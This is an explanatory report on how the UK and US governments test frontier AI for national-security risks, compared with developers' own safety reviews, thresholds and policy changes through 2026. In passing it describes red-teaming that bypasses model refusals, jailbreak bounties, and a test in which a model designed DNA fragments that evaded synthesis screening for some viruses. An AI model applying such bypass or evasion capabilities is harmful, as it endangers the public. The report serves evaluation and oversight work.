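# National-security evaluation of frontier AI and how it differs from developers' own safety review

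## What AI evaluations are and how governments came to run them

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or of how it responds when someone tries to misuse it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of a given time) run such tests before they release a product. Since 2023 the British and American governments have been running their own tests on many of the same models.

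The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute took its present name, gives several reasons for governments to run their own evaluations. One is independence, since a company has a stake in how its own product scores and also chooses which dangers to look for. Another is that a government that tests successive models can see how fast a dangerous skill is growing and prepare for it outside the companies, for instance by hardening its own networks. Finally, some tests require secret information. To judge whether a model would help an enemy, a tester has to know how that enemy works and where it gets stuck, and much of that knowledge is classified.

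In a developer safety review, a company asks whether its own model is fit for release and which protections it needs. In a national-security evaluation, a government asks what a hostile state, a gang or a terrorist could do with any developer's model, or what the model itself could do to the state. Neither kind of test guarantees safety, and the UK institute itself thought the science "too nascent" for outside testers to certify a system as safe.

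### One test, and how to read it

The UK institute makes heavy use of capture-the-flag challenges, a format that comes from hacking competitions. The testers set up a target computer, plant a weakness in it and hide a short string of text, the flag, where only a successful intruder could read it. They then connect the model to software, known as scaffolding, that lets it type commands, read what comes back and try again after an error. They tell the model to find the flag, and it passes if it returns the right string. A program can check the answer, so the testers can repeat the exercise many times on easier and harder targets.

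Suppose a model succeeds in seven attempts out of ten. Whether anyone should worry depends on things outside the score.

Testers need a threat model, which states who might cause harm, with what resources, by which steps and against which target. For example, a small criminal gang that wants to lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom can probably write a convincing email already, but may have nobody who knows how to get from one infected laptop to the central server. A model that can do that step would help the gang much more than one that can only improve the email. The UK institute found that performance varied greatly between branches of hacking, so failure in one branch is poor evidence about the others. It also wanted its tests to imitate the attacker in question. If the concern is a beginner, the prompts should read like a beginner's, and testers can take them from recorded sessions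 with real beginners.

Even a model's success at a relevant task may matter little if a gang could have got the same help from a search engine. Uplift is how much better someone does at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. The direct way to measure it is to give one group the model and another only the internet, then compare their results. Such studies are slow and need very careful design. Testers cannot ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they pick a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one and then have to show that the resemblance holds. The UK institute could not run these studies in every field, and used them to learn which levels of ability deserve concern, so that cheaper automated tests could then check models for those levels.

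A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the model may lack the skill or the testers may have failed to bring it out. Testers' efforts to bring out a model's skills are called elicitation. They include rewording the instructions, adding tools, allowing more time and computing power, training the model further on similar problems, and getting round its refusals. The UK institute admitted it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a motivated attacker would. Scores can also be too high if testers tune their tools on the same tasks they later score, so the institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

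Evaluators can test a model with or without its safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and account checks that stop users from getting harmful help. A test with the safeguards on measures what an ordinary customer could get, while a test with them off comes closer to what someone could get by bypassing them or stealing the model. A government planning for capable enemies needs the second kind of test, which it can rarely run without the developer's cooperation.

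The last question is when a result should lead to action. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government has said that further measures apply. The UK institute wanted to tie each threshold to a set of tests and decide in advance which scores would count as crossing it, because otherwise people could argue about where the threshold lies after seeing the scores. This work had only begun when the institute described the plan.

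Under the institute's pilot scheme, automated tests took one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. Worrying results triggered slower work, up to human uplift studies and full red-teaming, in which experts try by hand to get dangerous help from the model. This slower work could take several more weeks. A government tester who receives a model shortly before release may only have time for the automated tests.

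### The agencies involved

The main American tester of unreleased commercial models is a center within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that has traditionally worked on measurement. The center was first called the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. This report calls it CAISI throughout. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* traces its origin to a 2023 executive order. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

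The British government founded the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* calls it the first publicly backed body of its kind in the world. Its mission, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page, is to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI".

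Two American security agencies have expertise that the civilian institutes lack. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified systems, so it knows from experience how states break into networks. Its unit for AI is the AI Security Center. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, maintains the country's nuclear warheads. Much of the knowledge needed to grade a model's answers on nuclear weapon design is secret by law, and the NNSA is one of the few organizations that can grade them.

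CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes as a group of experts from several agencies who work on AI and national security. Evaluators from across government can take part in CAISI's tests and give feedback through the taskforce.

### From "safety" towards "security"

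Neither institute began with a legal right to see a company's unreleased models, so access depended on agreements with developers. In August 2024 the American institute announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. In roughly its first year, the UK institute reported on four large language models, carried out several pre-release tests and arranged to test jointly with the American institute.

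On 24 October 2024, President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), known as NSM-25. It was the first to fully divide the work of AI evaluation within the American government, by subject and by secrecy.

| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | AI Safety Institute | NSA, through its AI Security Center |
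| Chemical and biological weapons | AI Safety Institute | No permanent tester yet: a roadmap from several agencies and a pilot project at the Energy Department |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department, mainly the NNSA | Energy Department, mainly the NNSA |
| Models acting autonomously | AI Safety Institute | None assigned |

Biden made the civilian institute the companies' main contact and told it to seek, within 180 days, pre-release tests of at least two frontier models. Other agencies had to send it their results within 30 days of finishing a test, and if any of them found a model that could seriously harm public safety, the institute was to tell the developer. The NNSA was to complete its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model, testing it as delivered and, where appropriate, after further training that might make it more dangerous. Companies could refuse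 to have their models tested. Where appropriate, the unclassified tests were to cover privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression as well as weapons.

The first change was to narrow that broad scope, which Britain did before the United States. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and named chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as its concerns. Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start.

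On paper they were mostly right, because the institute's earlier list of priorities already put chemical, biological and cyber misuse first and did not include bias. The list did include the manipulation of people's beliefs, which the announcement did not mention. The additions were a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, closer work with the defence ministry's laboratory, and testing of a wider range of models. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He also kept one concern that does not fit easily under crime and espionage, which is that the models themselves might be dangerous.

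The American change went further and differed in character. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that CAISI would keep commercial systems "secure to our national security standards". Its tests would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick did not mention autonomous behaviour, which Biden had listed beside those three, though the words "such as" left room for it.

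Lutnick also gave CAISI jobs with little connection to safety in the older sense. It was to compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for hidden back doors in foreign models and guard American firms against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The stated purpose thus moved from safety to security in Britain, and to both security and industrial competition in the United States. Testing continued, and CAISI remained the companies' main contact and still led unclassified evaluations, much as under Biden's memorandum.

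On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had been renegotiated and remained in place. The agreements provide for government testing before a model's release, further assessment afterwards and joint research, and they allow work in classified settings. According to NIST, developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so CAISI can often measure abilities that a model's refusals would otherwise hide. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, a total that includes both released and unreleased models. The agreements are voluntary, and NIST claimed no power to delay a release. It described the changes that companies make in response to evaluations as "voluntary product improvements".

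A month later, in June 2026, Executive Order 14409 introduced the "covered frontier model", one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, rescinded and replaced NSM-25. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing speed of adoption, and noted that the new memorandum discards layers of review before deployment.

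The testing in NSPM-11 mostly concerns whether the AI tools that soldiers and intelligence officers will use are reliable and secure. NSPM-11 gave the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to propose standard test methods for such systems. The AI Security Center was to help build partnerships with willing companies to protect their technology, possibly including joint exercises in attacking it. The public text has no equivalent of Biden's specific orders to the NSA and the NNSA to find out how a misused model could help a hacker or a bomb-maker, though the classified annex that Trump ordered at the same time may have one. The Commerce Department, which was an addressee of Biden's memorandum, is not an addressee of NSPM-11.

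That left CAISI without the presidential memorandum that had spelled out its role as a tester, and some in Congress wanted to give that role a firmer basis. On 25 June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte to write the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). By mid-October the administration had instead renamed it CAISSI, a name that includes neither "safety" nor "security". "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI, and NIST now also uses it as the name of the general AI page it has kept since 2017 (NIST, *Super intelligence*, 2017).

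In December 2026 the two institutes are in very different positions. UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, after the government decided in July to scrap the technology ministry, as MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported. It still receives models before launch and still publishes results, most recently on 1 December, which The Straits Times covered in *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. CAISI still has a part in the American framework for testing models before release, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, but by November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. The White House has asked the companies to police themselves under a voluntary September accord. Its timetable calls for internal teams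 and outside auditors by the end of the year and a first meeting of an independent oversight committee by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report of 4 December.

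## How a company safety review differs from a national-security evaluation

The September accord calls for companies to police themselves. To do that, they need rules for judging their own models, and most large developers have them. METR, a nonprofit that itself tests frontier models, surveyed twelve companies with published rules in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, and nine name conditions under which they would hold back a release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use different terms but follow much the same steps.

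### The steps of a company review

The first step in a review is choosing which harms to consider. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for the model to lead to the harm, OpenAI must be able to measure how close the model is to doing so, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be new, meaning that the same attacker could not have caused it at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research meet all five criteria.

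OpenAI keeps nuclear and radiological weapons on a second list of subjects for research. If a model proved dangerous in this area, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government, partly because so much of the information is classified. OpenAI handles persuasion, including covert influence campaigns, outside the framework, through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, lists harmful manipulation alongside weapons, cyberattack and the risks from the models themselves.

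Companies then set thresholds. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it would significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI must then have safeguards ready before release. At the Critical level, the model would create a danger with no ready precedent, and OpenAI needs safeguards even during development. Anthropic divides chemical and biological risk by type of weapon, with CB-1 covering known weapons and CB-2 novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, dated 9 June, gives both definitions from version 3.3 of the company's policy. The version in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is 3.4. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and METR quotes them from version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework.

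| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | "Novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Give meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Enable the expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish with laboratory equipment and no human |
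| OpenAI, cyber, High | Not specified | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Not specified | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Help significantly in making or obtaining, and then using, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage |
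| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Replace the rare specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon |
| Google DeepMind, weapons of mass destruction, level 1 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Help enough to add to the expected harm at a severe scale |

The weapons thresholds mostly describe attackers with little money or training. OpenAI ties its High level to terrorism "by non-state actors using known reference-class threats", and Google DeepMind's threshold covers attackers with no more than medium resources. A hostile government with its own weapons laboratory falls outside both. OpenAI's Critical level could cover such a government, since governments employ experts, but only for a threat that is new and highly dangerous.

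Anthropic's policy used to name states. Version 2.2, which METR quotes, had a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)", including by speeding up their existing work. The well-resourced team in CB-2 could also belong to a state, but a model now reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for a specialist the team does not have. A model could therefore greatly speed up a state program that already employs those specialists and still be below the threshold. By contrast, one threat scenario in the Meta framework that METR surveyed is a group with extensive resources that can "meaningfully accelerate" the development of a new biological agent.

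Companies sensibly concentrate on amateurs, whose requests they can refuse and whose accounts they can monitor and close. They have far less control over a government that can steal a model or train its own. OpenAI's cyber thresholds still apply to governments, because they depend only on what the model can do, whoever is using it. The company also lists the hacking of "military or industrial systems" among the risks at the Critical level.

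After setting the thresholds, the company tests the model. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Mythos 5 in-house, on several versions saved during training, including one without the usual refusals. Some of the chemical and biological tests were automated. In others, specialists tried to plan an attack with the model's help or took part in uplift studies.

The results are rarely conclusive. Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5 had reached CB-1, so it assumed the model had and added the safeguards for that level. These include filters that scan conversations in real time, checks on who may bypass the filters, quick responses to new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and security against theft. Fable 5, the version for the general public, has further filters for cyberattack and advanced biology. In Anthropic's own apps, a request that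 triggers one of these goes to an older, weaker model.

The company then attacks its own safeguards. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and hundreds of people have taken part. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in October 2026 it met its goal of building an internal method that could match or beat their combined efforts against its weapons filters. When it set the goal, Anthropic hoped the method would eventually keep it ahead of "even state-sponsored threat actors". Beating the bounty hunters doesn't show that the method can do this, because a state's team could be larger, more patient and better paid.

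At OpenAI, a committee of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group then recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. A board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement on capabilities.

In 2026, OpenAI judged whether its own model had crossed a threshold the company had set, while it was also rewriting the rules. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra had. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company paused two weeks of training and put its largest planned training run on hold. According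 to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was rewriting the framework because its models were nearing levels that had been hypothetical when it drew most of them up in 2023. The new rules are not necessarily weaker. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed to pass a safety review at each stage, from research to internal use to public release, and OpenAI was holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its standards.

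The last step is to publish a system card, a report on what the company tested and found. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages. Much of it covers topics that a defence ministry would be unlikely to ask about, such as how the model responds to users who talk about self-harm, whether it is politically even-handed, and the model's welfare.

### The steps of a national-security evaluation

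Governments publish much less about their methods. When CAISI announced its new agreements in May 2026, Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, found it unclear which standards the center would use. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, said that tests of capability "are only as good as the threat models behind them" and that CAISI should publish its threat models. The main steps can still be inferred from the purpose of such an evaluation, and a hypothetical case can illustrate them.

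Suppose a hostile state wants to be able to cut off the water supply of several cities during a crisis. The evaluators start with what their intelligence services know about which of the state's units would do the work, what that unit has attempted before, and how far it got.

They then look for the step that holds the unit back. The unit might have plenty of competent hackers but only thirty specialists who understand the machines that control pumps and valves, and a team of these specialists might need months to prepare an attack on one waterworks. Because the unit is short of specialists, it would gain little from a model that made them slightly better, but a model that let ordinary hackers do their work could allow it to prepare attacks on dozens of cities at once.

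The third step is to test whether the model helps ordinary hackers attack a waterworks. The evaluators could build a copy of a waterworks' control network and compare ordinary hackers who have the model with those who do not. A general hacking score would be a poor substitute because a model's performance varies so much between types of hacking.

Next the evaluators estimate when the hostile state will have this capability. The state could steal the tested model, rent a competitor's, download an open-weight model or train its own. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes the most advanced American models as vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party, which could quickly adapt them to its own ends. The estimate matters because defences take time. If the waterworks need two years to replace their equipment and the hostile state will have the capability in one,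 the government has to find a quicker defence, such as disconnecting the pumps from the internet.

Finally, the result goes to the people who can use it. The equipment manufacturer needs to know which flaws to fix, and the waterworks need a warning. Intelligence officers can watch for signs that the unit has begun to use AI, and diplomats can raise the matter in talks. In a similar example from CSET, a body such as CAISI receives a report that models have become better at hacking and passes it to the Department of Homeland Security. CSET also sees a case for keeping some results secret for a time, so officials can prepare before adversaries learn what is possible. But it sees strong reasons to publish even rather sensitive findings, because people outside government can act on them too and heavy secrecy could breed mistrust abroad.

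### Point by point

| | Developer safety review | National-security evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | May we release this model, and with which safeguards? | What could an adversary do with this capability, and how should the country prepare? |
| Adversary | Mostly novices and groups with modest resources; sometimes a well-resourced team | Particular states, criminal groups and terrorists, including the best-funded |
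| Models | The company's own | Any developer's, including foreign and open-weight models |
| Information | Unreleased versions, training records, what customers do with the model | Intelligence on adversaries, classified weapons data, and as much access to the model as the developer grants |
| Decision | Release, restrict, delay or add safeguards | Patch, defend, collect intelligence or negotiate |
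| Audience | Customers, regulators and the public | Officials, often in secret, and sometimes the developer |
| Liability | Legal duties under state and European rules, and possible lawsuits | Mainly political |
| Incentive | Avoid a disaster, but also release on time | Avoid surprise, but also keep the developers' cooperation |

Liability has changed most in the past year or so. Companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily, but a California law quoted by METR, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. OpenAI now has a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its regulatory obligations, which covers manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattack. Such a legal duty can make a company more careful about what it promises as well as about keeping its promises.

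A company's incentives can affect the result of its safety review. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research center on AI governance, reports that Anthropic made this argument about its own earlier policy. Under that policy, a model reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very burdensome safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a threshold had been reached. It is unusual for a company to admit this about itself. Companies do not always act on this incentive, however. OpenAI declared Astra Critical even though doing so placed a considerable burden on the company.

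Government testers do not sell the model, but they have interests too. CAISI is supposed to help American industry as well as test its models, and because its agreements are voluntary, a developer that dislikes how it is treated can withdraw. A security service may also prefer to keep a new hacking capability secret and use it.

In practice the two kinds of test overlap a great deal. Both use simulated attacks, expert red-teaming and uplift trials, and both need people who know how to get the most out of a model. Sometimes the same test serves both purposes. The UK institute tested Mythos 5's hacking skills, cyber safeguards and behavior, and Anthropic published the results in its system card. The NNSA evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. When Microsoft signed its agreement with CAISI, Natasha Crampton, who is in charge of responsible AI at the company, wrote that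 tech companies could not run tests "tied to national security and public safety" on their own.

Companies' work also overlaps with the government's. Anthropic checks whether its models could automate research quickly enough to disrupt "the global balance of power", a question that goes beyond product safety. It gives Mythos 5 to vetted organizations that protect important software, so that defenders can use it before comparable models spread. Companies also have their own intelligence, because they can see who tries to misuse their products. Microsoft and OpenAI already work together to monitor attackers' activity, and CSET wants companies and the government to share information with each other.

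### One score, two readings

The difference is easiest to see when a company's safety reviewers and national-security evaluators consider the same test result. Suppose that, in a hypothetical test, a model completes a simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 runs.

If each try has a 30 percent chance of success, it has a 70 percent chance of failure. An attacker who tries five times fails every time with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.7⁵, which is about 17 percent. The chance of at least one success is therefore

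1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83, or 83 percent.

This calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the tries are independent, so that a failure doesn't make the next try any less likely to succeed. A model might always succeed against three types of network in ten and never against the other seven. It would still score 3 out of 10 on a mixed set, but its chance of succeeding against a randomly chosen network would be 30 percent whether it had one try or five.

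The calculation also assumes that nobody notices the failures. Suppose instead that the defender notices half of them and shuts the attacker out for good. The attacker can then go on to another try only after a failure that went unnoticed, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Over five tries the chance of success is

0.3 × (1 + 0.35 + 0.35² + 0.35³ + 0.35⁴) ≈ 0.46.

Even with unlimited tries, it would stay at about 46 percent, because by the fifth try nearly every attack has either succeeded or been caught.

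Ten runs are also very few. With 3 successes in 10, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7 to 65 percent. Over five independent and unnoticed tries, the chance of at least one success would therefore be between about 29 percent and more than 99 percent.

Suppose a company receives this result and has set its threshold at 5 successes in 10, another invented figure. The model is below the threshold, so the company can release it with its ordinary safeguards. Real attackers try more than once, but customers use the model through the company's servers, where filters can block the request and staff can close the account after the first suspicious attempt. The company can therefore prevent the five unblocked attempts that the 83 percent depends on.

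A defence planner cannot count on any of this, because the attacker may have a stolen copy or a similar foreign model with no filters. For the planner, the number of targets matters as much as the score. If there are 100 networks like the one in the test and the attacker tries each of them five times, the planner should expect about 83 break-ins under the original assumptions. The better detection in the example would cut that to about 46, and the planner can compare its cost with the damage from the 37 break-ins it would prevent. The planner's calculation does not use the company's threshold, and a model that scored 2 out of 10 would still get into about 67 networks.

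### Claude Mythos 5 and the CB-2 threshold

Anthropic faced a real case of this kind in June 2026 with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has the extra filters and is open to everyone, while Mythos 5 has some of them lifted and is available only to a few trusted partners. Before releasing either, Anthropic had to decide whether the model had reached CB-2, the threshold at which it could replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing new biological and chemical weapons.

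The strongest evidence that it had came from a harmless task, working out how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, were each paired with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours and used Mythos 5. Independent experts graded the plans, and two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

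Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, at least on this task. The result is striking but fragile, because with only three teams on each side, one unusually good generalist could change it. Every team had the model, so the time saved is the graders' estimate rather than a measurement. No team grew any rice, so the exercise compared only written plans.

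Other tests supported the same conclusion. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, gave Mythos 5 an RNA sequence design problem that it had also given to 57 people from the top of the US job market in that field. The model did better than three quarters of them on average at designing sequences, and better than nine in ten at predicting how given sequences would perform. Experts who used the model to plan attacks called it the strongest they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

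The evidence against CB-2 was mostly about the model's judgement. The model was good at combining published knowledge but rarely had ideas the reviewers considered new. It preferred complicated designs to simple ones that were more likely to work. It often noticed a flaw in a plan and carried on anyway, and its first plans were too optimistic. In one trial, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also pointed out that it could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory, and that models tend to do worse in real work than in tests.

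Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It wrote in the same document that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It expected the model to speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and to materially improve their chances of success.

The two statements are consistent because CB-2 is about replacing experts, and the teams in question already have experts. Under the state-program threshold in Anthropic's version 2.2, or under Meta's wording, the same findings would have been much stronger evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. The verdict therefore depended on Anthropic's wording of the threshold as well as the model's abilities. Anthropic still saw risk below the threshold, so it put new biology filters on Fable 5 and set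 up a separate program for vetted researchers who need what the filters block.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a revised threshold for novel weapons among the changes since the previous report. In September, Anthropic again placed the successor model, Mythos 5.1, above CB-1 and short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

The June system card includes results that had little bearing on the release but would matter to a government. In one test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and get past the screening that DNA synthesis companies apply to their orders. It succeeded for 2 of 10 viruses, against at least one screening method. Anthropic's lowest level of concern begins at 10 out of 10, so the result did not count against release, and the company doubted that the scores would carry over to real life. A government that relies on this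 screening would want to know which two viruses and which method were involved, and would want the gap fixed whether or not Anthropic released the model.

Anthropic believed that a highly capable state that made a determined attempt had "a significant chance" of getting at the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the model. It still judged the overall risk of catastrophe to be low, though higher than for any earlier model, partly because it did not think such states were making these attempts a priority. An intelligence service is in a much better position than a software company to judge the intentions of foreign governments.

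## The case for testing by the security agencies

An intelligence service's knowledge of foreign governments is also the best reason to let it run the tests. Suppose the NSA has watched a foreign hacking unit fail for months to get past one make of router. It can test a model on the same router to learn whether AI could soon help the unit get past it. Civilian testers who hadn't seen the intelligence would not know which router to pick. If the NSA told them and they published the test, the foreign unit might realize that the Americans had been watching it.

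Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in May 2026 that it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported this and his view that the Commerce Department should take part too.

Himes argued for access, which a security agency can have without being in charge. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an April report on the NSA's own use of Anthropic's Mythos model, notes that the NSA's British counterparts have said they got Mythos through the UK AI Security Institute. The case for putting the NSA in charge therefore depends on how much the agency can tell a civilian tester. It can probably share a fair amount, since CAISI's agreements already allow CAISI to work in classified settings. But intelligence agencies guard their sources closely,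 and a tester who gets only a summary of the intelligence will build a cruder test.

### Executive Order 14409, section 3

President Trump gave the NSA the central role on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the order was a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director. Cairncross was one of the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing its reports.

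Section 3, on testing, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to carry out two tasks. They had to consult several other officials, including the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

The first task, in clause (a), was to build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how well a model must do on it to count as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the White House and CISA. Read literally, this means the director sets the threshold. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) takes this to mean that the director also decides which models meet it, and the order names nobody else who could. The Office of Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) also treats the determination as the NSA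 director's. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

Clause (b) called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". It can help the government choose those partners, who get early access so they can use the model to protect critical infrastructure such as banks and power companies.

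The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. If a company planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reported that Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. His adviser David Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases. Thirty days leaves testers little time for uplift studies and expert red-teaming once the automated tests are done.

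In clause (c), Trump ruled out using section 3 to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The government can ask for a model, but this section gives it no power to demand one or to stop a release.

Developers can choose whether to hand over a model, but clause (a) does not require their consent for an assessment, so the NSA can assess any model it can obtain. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that a company can decline to take part but cannot decline or contest the label. Clause (b) does at least let developers ask about a model before they finish it.

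The benchmark covers only cyber capability, so it would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking. Biden's memorandum also covered biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but Trump rescinded it three days after signing the order.

The memorandum that replaced it, NSPM-11, supports the NSA's work in other ways. The White House asked for a plan for high-security computing centers, including a test range for national-security uses of AI, if the money is available. It also told the Director of National Intelligence to make foreign AI a priority for collection and analysis. The agencies' partnerships with willing companies could include joint red-teaming, sharing threat intelligence, and vetting staff. One purpose is to prevent malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. If all this happens, the people who test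 American models could also learn how far behind foreign models are, which they need to know to estimate how long the country has to prepare.

### The framework since August

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The next day, officials went over the final version with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Officials had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

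According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, the government would keep the models in high-security environments, log who used them and have officials from several agencies review them. It was unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. Employees would also have limited access to the models during the review, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) took "employees" to mean the developer's own. If so, a company that uses its newest model to write software could lose that help for up to a month.

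The White House also told developers that the program would not include open-weight models. Semafor cited a Politico report that the vetting would cover only American developers' top products.

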